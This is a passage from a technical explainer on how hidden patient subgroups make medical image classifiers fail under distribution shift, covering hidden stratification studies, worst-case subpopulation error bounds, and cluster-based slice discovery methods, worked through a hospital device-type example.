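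Reddy and colleagues also show that a hidden cause can reverse the trend a model learns. In their simulation, the outcome rises with the input in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. Training with group DRO gave a similar result. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden cause improved predictions in new environments, so recording more about each case may help where changing the training method does not.

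These census results don't give a rate for hospitals. A company or hospital group with labels from several sites could measure one by comparing the reweighted error at each site with the observed error. Any difference beyond sampling error is the within-group term. Mandoline made a similar comparison in its tests on sentence pairs from new genres, described earlier.

The relation between inputs and labels may be less likely to change for images than for tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* argues that input shifts are more common in computer vision because people label different images consistently. In medicine, this may depend on where the label comes from. A radiologist labels a scan from the same image the classifier receives, so the label depends mostly on the input. A label based on a biopsy or the patient's later illness also depends on facts not in the image,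 which can change while the images stay the same.

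## When the groups that matter are not recorded

A group's error rate can also change because the group contains two kinds of patient that the records do not tell apart. Suppose a quarter of the type C source cases come from intensive care and the rest from ordinary wards. The classifier gets half of the intensive-care cases wrong and a tenth of the ward cases, which averages out to the observed 20%. In deployment, intensive-care patients make up 60% of type C cases:

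| Type C patients | Error rate | Source cases | Source mistakes | Deployment cases | Deployment mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 10% | 300 | 30 | 280 | 28 |
| Intensive care | 50% | 100 | 50 | 420 | 210 |
| All | 20% in source, 34% in deployment | 400 | 80 | 700 | 238 |

The error rate on type C rises to 34%, which raises the total error to 15.5%, or 310 mistakes in 2,000 cases instead of 212. The recorded shares of the three device types still match those used to calculate the 10.6% error rate. As in the previous section, the 95% limits of 13.05% for this mix and 24.6% for any mix are both too low.

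The intensive-care patients on type C are a hidden subgroup. Nothing has changed within either kind of patient, so this is still subpopulation shift, but between finer groups than the recorded ones. If the records included the ward, there would be four groups, with shares of 40%, 25%, 14% and 21%, and their error rates would give the overall error of exactly 15.5%. The rise in error on type C equals the growth in the hidden subgroup's share times the gap between the two error rates. Here the share grew by 35 percentage points and the gap is 40 points, so the rise is 14 points. A hidden subgroup therefore doesn't change the group's error rate if its share stays the same or if its error rate matches that of the rest of the group.

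Checking for unusual images may not reveal such a change. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which detectors for unusual images missed harmful changes in subgroup proportions because each image still resembled the source data. The total variation allowance from the previous section would cover the change, since the distribution inside type C moves by at most 0.35. But the limit for type C would then be 55%, and the hospital would have to know that 0.35 bound.

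### Hidden stratification in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) called this problem *hidden stratification* and measured it in several datasets. In its best-known example, a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 over all the test images. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) points out that the patients without a drain are the clinically important ones, since the others are already being treated.

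In a second dataset, a classifier for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The classifier detected 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Both groups were small, but their differences from the overall result were statistically significant.

The third medical dataset contained X-rays of bones and joints labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. Poor labels may partly explain the low AUC for degenerative disease. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that the original labels marked only 60% of the cases with degenerative disease as abnormal. Counting errors against such labels gives a wrong group error rate even if the group is recorded.

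To see how such gaps arise, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday images with 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad labels only. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on its broad class. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals fell from 69% to 65%. When they instead gave a quarter of the dolphins random wrong labels, accuracy on dolphins fell to 73%.

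The 2019 study describes three ways to look for hidden subgroups. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and someone labels the test cases with them. This misses any subgroup the expert did not think of, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. In *error auditing*, a reviewer compares the classifier's mistakes with its correct answers and looks for patterns. In the running example, 50 of the 80 mistakes on type C (63%) involve intensive-care patients, compared with 50 of the 320 correct answers (16%). A reviewer with access to the charts would probably notice this difference. Error auditing works less well for rare subgroups, which may account for only a handful of mistakes. In the third method, a program searches for clusters of similar cases.

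Other studies give a more mixed picture. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a retrospective study on the website of Harrison.ai, which sells imaging software, tested a network that reached AUCs of 0.981 on simple pneumothorax and 0.997 on tension pneumothorax. Performance in every subgroup examined was statistically non-inferior to performance on the whole test set. However, the study counted a difference in AUC as clinically significant only above 0.05, so it does not rule out smaller gaps. It also does not rule out gaps in subgroups it did not examine.

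The attributes that hospitals usually record may also be the wrong ones. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, which examined mammograms, found that architectural distortion (a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue) raised the risk of a missed abnormality after accounting for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, so a hospital that grouped its cases only by those two attributes would not have found this problem.

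### A limit that needs no groups

Some guarantee is possible even if nobody can name the subgroup, provided it is not too small. Suppose a subpopulation makes up a share a of the source, where a is at least α, and the classifier's error rate on it is R₀. If R₁ is the error rate on the remaining cases, the source error is

R_S = a R₀ + (1 − a) R₁

Since R₁ cannot be negative, R₀ is at most R_S/a, which is at most R_S/α. An error rate cannot exceed 1 either, so

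R₀ ≤ min(1, R_S/α)

For α = 10%, the limit in the example is 6.8%/0.1 = 68%. An earlier section applied this calculation to type C, but the limit holds for every subpopulation of that size, however it is defined. The limit can't be lower, because a subpopulation of 400 source cases could include all 272 mistakes. For subpopulations that may be smaller than 6.8% of the source, the limit is 100%. Sampling error raises the 68% limit only moderately, to 75%, because the exact 95% upper limit on the source error is 7.5%. This needs no correction for the number of subpopulations, because all their limits use the same upper limit on the source error.

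Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give a formula for the worst average loss over all such subpopulations, from which the same limit follows. One chooses the number η that minimises

E[(loss − η)₊]/α + η

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, this expression is a straight line in η between 0 and 1 and rises outside that range on either side. The minimum is therefore at one of the two ends, R_S/α at η = 0 or 1 at η = 1.

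The limit applies to the whole deployment caseload if that caseload is itself a subpopulation of the source, meaning that no kind of patient has become more than 1/α times as common. Intensive-care patients on type C grew from 2.5% of all cases to 21%, a factor of 8.4, so α is 1/8.4, or 11.9%, and the limit is 57%. This limit holds, unlike those based on device types, but it is nearly four times the true error of 15.5%.

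Using the device types as well gives a lower limit. If no kind of patient has grown more than c-fold within its device type, each device's error rate has grown at most c-fold, and so

R_T ≤ c Σ q_g R_g

The target error is thus at most c times the reweighted error. Intensive-care patients grew from 25% to 60% of type C, a factor of 2.4, so with a reweighted error of 10.6% the limit is 25.4%. To keep the limit within a tolerance of 12%, a hospital would need c to be at most 12/10.6, or 1.13. It would have to know that no kind of patient had increased its share of a device type by a factor of more than 1.13, which few hospitals could know.

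Duchi and colleagues explain that this kind of limit is so high because the worst subpopulation can consist of the very cases the classifier got wrong, including those it got wrong by chance. If every patient had the same 6.8% chance of an incorrect result, no real subgroup would have an error rate above 6.8%, but the limit for α = 10% would still be 68%. They therefore consider only subpopulations that differ in their inputs, and assume that the relation between input and label stays the same.

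### Restricting the shift to chosen attributes

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) let the user choose which attributes, Z, may shift. Z can be recorded categories such as device type, continuous quantities such as age, or a text description of the image. μ(Z) is the classifier's error rate on cases with a given value of Z. The *worst-case subpopulation performance* W_α is the highest average of μ(Z) over any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source and differs from it only in its distribution of Z.

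This is a tail average. One sorts the source cases by μ(Z), takes the worst share α and averages their error rates. Financial analysts use the same quantity, under the name *conditional value-at-risk*, for the average loss of a portfolio in its worst outcomes. Its dual form replaces the search over infinitely many subpopulations with a search for a single number:

W_α = min over η of { E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α + η }

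The minimum occurs where η is the error rate at the border of the worst share α.

In the example, let Z be the device type and α be 20%. The worst fifth of the source contains all the type C cases, which are 10% of the source, and an equal number of type B cases. Its average error rate is half of 20% plus half of 8%, or 14%. The dual gives the same number. With η at 8%, only type C's error rate exceeds η, by 12 points. Multiplying this excess by type C's 10% share gives 1.2 points, dividing by 0.2 gives 6, and adding η gives 14%. The limit that uses no group information would be 34%.

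With recorded categories, this is the same as the earlier cap on growth, with the cap set to 1/α = 5. Unlike the earlier form, the new one can handle many attributes at once, including continuous ones, without dividing them into cells. In the medical data of Li, Namkoong and Xia, the error of a model for drug doses varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone, so a user who checked the two separately would have missed the larger variation.

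The choice of Z determines how cautious the bound is. W_α equals the source error R_S when Z is empty, and min(1, R_S/α) when Z contains every input and the true label, because μ(Z) is then either 0 or 1 for each case. Adding an attribute to Z covers more possible shifts, but it can also raise the bound and makes μ(Z) harder to estimate.

### Estimating the tail average

When Z is continuous, μ(Z) is not observed, because each labelled case shows only whether the classifier was right. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore estimate W_α in two stages, on labelled data not used to train the classifier.

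In the first stage, they train a second model on part of the data to predict each case's loss from Z. In the second, they apply this model to the remaining cases and calculate the tail average of its predictions. They then correct for the model's mistakes by adding the average of

τ(Z) × (actual loss − predicted loss)

over the remaining cases. The factor τ(Z) is 1/α for cases that the model places in the worst share α, and 0 for the others. If the model predicts an average error rate of 12% for the worst fifth, and the classifier actually gets 14% of those cases wrong, the correction adds 2 points. The procedure uses cross-fitting, described earlier, so that every case contributes to both stages.

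The correction makes the estimate *debiased* by removing the main effect of errors in the second model. The width of the confidence interval therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even if the model learns more slowly. The interval's coverage approaches its stated level only as the sample grows, and this result assumes that the model approaches the true μ(Z) fast enough. A separate error bound for finite samples depends on how well the model predicts losses on new cases, not on how many attributes Z has. This bound is proportional to 1/α, so halving the size of the subpopulation doubles it. The paper also argues that a similar estimator by Subbaswamy and colleagues is not properly debiased because it treats η as a second quantity to estimate separately.

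A weak second model makes the classifier look safer than it is. The corrected estimate is close to the observed error rate among the cases that the second model ranks as worst. If the second model ranks cases badly, those cases will not be the true worst share, and their average error rate will be lower. In the example, a second model that couldn't distinguish the devices would pick a random fifth of the cases, and the estimate would be about 6.8% instead of 14%.

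### The certificate and the experiments

A user who has a maximum acceptable loss but no particular α can solve for α instead. The *certificate* α* is the smallest α for which W_α stays within the tolerance. With device type as Z, and α between 10% and 40%, W_α is 8% + 1.2%/α, which equals the hospital's tolerance of 12% at α* = 30%. Every subpopulation defined by device type that makes up at least 30% of the source therefore has an error rate of at most 12%. This guarantee doesn't cover the deployment mix, because type C's share has grown 3.5-fold, and a subpopulation that makes up 30% of the source can increase a type's share at most 3.3-fold. The limit R_S/α, which needs no groups, meets the tolerance only for subpopulations that make up at least 57% of the source.

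A smaller certificate is better. When users choose α themselves, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting it to the share of the smallest known group that should be safe. In their data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients, they used the smallest racial group aged 50 or over, which gave α = 5%.

The warfarin data covered 4,788 patients, and Z contained all the available features. Linear regression did about as well as three other models, two of them far more flexible, even for the worst 5% of patients, which is an argument for using the simpler model. But for every model, the loss on the worst 5% was much higher than the average loss, up to six times as high.

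The second experiment used satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, and compared four neural networks that had similar accuracy on images from before 2014. The researchers estimated W_α for the log loss on those older images, then checked the networks on images from 2016 to 2018:

| Network | Older images, accuracy | Older images, loss | Newer images, accuracy | Newer images, loss | Newer images from Africa, accuracy | Newer images from Africa, loss |
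|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as α shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT also did best on the newer images, so choosing by the worst-case estimate would have picked the right network without using those images. This is modest evidence because it comes from only four networks, and it concerns only their ranking. A hospital that wants an upper limit on loss would also need to know how often later losses stay below the estimated worst case.

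### When the harmful attribute is missing

In the example, the limit fails because an attribute is missing. The deployment mix, judged by device type alone, corresponds to a subpopulation with a share of 1/3.5, or 28.6%, and W_α at that share is 12.2%. The true error is 15.5%, above even the 14% limit for α = 20%, which allows device shares to grow fivefold.

Adding the ward to Z does not change W_α at α = 20%, because the worst fifth of the source includes every type C case either way. But intensive-care patients on type C have become 8.4 times as common, so the hospital has to use α = 11.9%. W_α is then 18.1%, and this limit holds. If the ward is not recorded, the hospital cannot tell that 20% is too large.

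Even when the right attribute is recorded, the bound is guaranteed only if the target is a subpopulation of the source. An untested device type, or images garbled by a new software fault, have no counterpart in the source, so no value of α covers them. The error rate at each value of Z must also be the same in the target as in the source. Duchi and colleagues consider the corresponding assumption about labels reasonable when people assign the label by looking at the input. They are more doubtful about tasks such as predicting reoffending, where unmeasured differences in income or location can change the relation between input and label from group to group. An extension of their method allows for such change up to a limit that the user must supply.

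### Finding groups by clustering

If nobody has recorded the harmful attribute, a program may still find traces of it in the images. Searching for sets of similar cases with unusually high error is called *slice discovery*.

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, starts with a standard classifier, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before making a prediction. GEORGE takes the features from the last layer before the output, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and clusters the cases of each label separately. It sets the number of clusters automatically, then splits the clusters further because ordinary clustering often missed small groups. Group DRO can then use the clusters as its groups.

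One reason to expect this to work is that if two subgroups with the same label had the same distribution of features, the classifier would make the same predictions on both and so have the same error rate. A large gap in error rates therefore means that the features differ, though they may not differ enough for a clustering program to separate the subgroups cleanly. The researchers checked how well the best-matching cluster recovered subgroups they already knew to be weak, using precision (the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup) and recall (the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains).

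| Weak subgroup | Share of its label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit 8, made rare | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, features from another network | 6% | 93% | 68% |

GEORGE found the cluster for the digit 8 in 80% of its runs, the one for biopsied lesions in 70%, and the others in all of them. Recall was high, but precision was often low. The cluster with most of the blond men consisted mainly of blond women. As a result, the error rate in the worst cluster was often well below that in the worst known subgroup:

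| Dataset | Overall error | Worst cluster | Worst known subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.7% | 23.2% | 36.7% |
| Digits | 1.8% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| CelebA | 4.3% | 43.3% | 59.7% |

A user could have seen from these figures that each low overall error hid a serious problem. But the worst cluster's error was not an upper limit, since the true worst-subgroup error was higher by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and 16.4 on CelebA. With features from the other network, the worst cluster in CelebA had an error rate of 66.1%, above the true figure. That network's features worked less well on the other datasets, and a user without subgroup labels would have had little basis for choosing between the two networks.

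Nearly half of the benign skin images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. Clustering also split the images without patches into lesions that had needed a biopsy and lesions that had not, a distinction the researchers had not set out to label. The AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 for the biopsied lesions. Sohoni and colleagues warn that a single threshold chosen from the overall result would miss more cancers than intended in cases that doctors find difficult.

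### Newer methods for missing records

CAPRA, the 2026 method from *Beyond Metadata*, uses attributes that people can name, such as age, sex, camera type and image quality. Programs predict each attribute from the image, and CAPRA adjusts the predicted probabilities using a small set of images for which the attributes are recorded. It then gives most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and that are associated with large differences in performance. At deployment it requires only the images.

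Li and colleagues compared CAPRA's groups with the recorded attribute that mattered most in each dataset. They also tested groups made by clustering the images alone and groups from ExMap, which clusters heat maps of the image areas that influenced the classifier.

| Images | Agreement, images alone | Agreement, ExMap | Agreement, CAPRA | Performance gap, true records | Performance gap, CAPRA's groups |
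|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 37.6% | 37.4% | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin lesions | 29.1% | 27.8% | 81.7% | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 72.2% | 84.2% | 70.5% | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

CAPRA recovered the groups much better on two of the datasets, but both alternatives did better on chest X-rays. The performance gaps between its groups are less reliable. They were three to four times the true size on the retinal images and chest X-rays, but about a third of the true size on the skin lesions, where a hospital relying on them would have badly underestimated the gap.

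The attribute with the largest differences also varied. On retinal images it was age, with a gap of 18.2 points in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label). On skin lesions it was location on the body, with a gap of 50.3 points. So no standard list of attributes would suit every classifier. On retinal images, 2% to 5% of the metadata was enough for most of the benefit, so the small set need not be expensive to collect. But CAPRA can only consider attributes that someone has thought to include, and according to the paper, its predicted attributes are no substitute for true records.

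In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that clustering a classifier's features can hide technical problems, because the network learns to ignore differences in how a machine took the image. They instead cluster images by how much of each consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine detail. Noise, blur and the characteristics of particular machines all affect these proportions.

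One study trained classifiers for three conditions on X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from that system and three other sources. AUC varied more between the study's image clusters than between random clusters with the same sizes and label mix, in some cases almost twice as much. Images that fitted into no large cluster often had a much lower AUC, though on one Spanish dataset it was higher for two of the conditions. The differences had no obvious visual or demographic explanation, so a hospital could learn that a classifier does worse on some images and still not know what to fix.

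### Why discovered groups do not restore the guarantee

Clusters can replace device types in the reweighting formula only if each cluster's error rate stays the same. A cluster that mixes two kinds of patient has the same weakness as type C. Suppose a program splits type C into two clusters, and the first contains 80% of the intensive-care patients and 20% of the ward patients. In the source, 57% of the patients in the first cluster are intensive-care patients, which is a higher precision than for most of the subgroups that GEORGE recovered. Suppose also that the classifier's error rate on each kind of patient is the same in both clusters.

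| Type C | Source cases | Source mistakes | Source error rate | Deployment cases | Expected mistakes | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 140 | 46 | 32.9% | 392 | 129 | 174 |
| Cluster 2 | 260 | 34 | 13.1% | 308 | 40 | 64 |

Reweighting by cluster gives an estimated overall error of 12.1%. This closes less than a third of the gap between 10.6% and the true error of 15.5%, because intensive-care patients have become more common within both clusters. The error rate in the worst cluster suggests a limit of 32.9% for any mix of patients, but the error rate on intensive-care patients is 50%.

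Confidence limits do not fix this. A program that searches for clusters with many mistakes will find some that are bad only by chance, so the hospital should find the clusters with one part of the labelled data and count mistakes in another. If it counts mistakes in half of the type C data, the first cluster will have about 70 cases. With 23 mistakes among them, the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 43%. This limit is valid for the cluster as it was in the source, but it is still below 50%.

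GEORGE also has a problem in deployment. It clusters the cases of each label separately, so a hospital that has not labeled its new cases cannot directly count how many fall into each cluster. CAPRA's groups and clusters based on image detail avoid this problem because they depend only on the image.

Some subgroups cannot be identified from the images. If images from the two kinds of patient had the same distribution, but one kind had the disease more often, the classifier could have different error rates on them. No clustering of the images could then separate the two kinds. The argument behind GEORGE does not rule this out, because it compares only cases with the same label.

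If the hospital knew how often each kind of patient is assigned to each cluster, it could correct the proportions and error rates as it would for misrecorded devices. To find out, it would first have to look up the ward for a sample of patients. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* states that detecting hidden stratification requires metadata that identify the subsets. Clusters can suggest which metadata to look for. In the example, admission records for the 400 source and 700 deployment cases from type C would be enough to calculate the 15.5%, without any new diagnoses.
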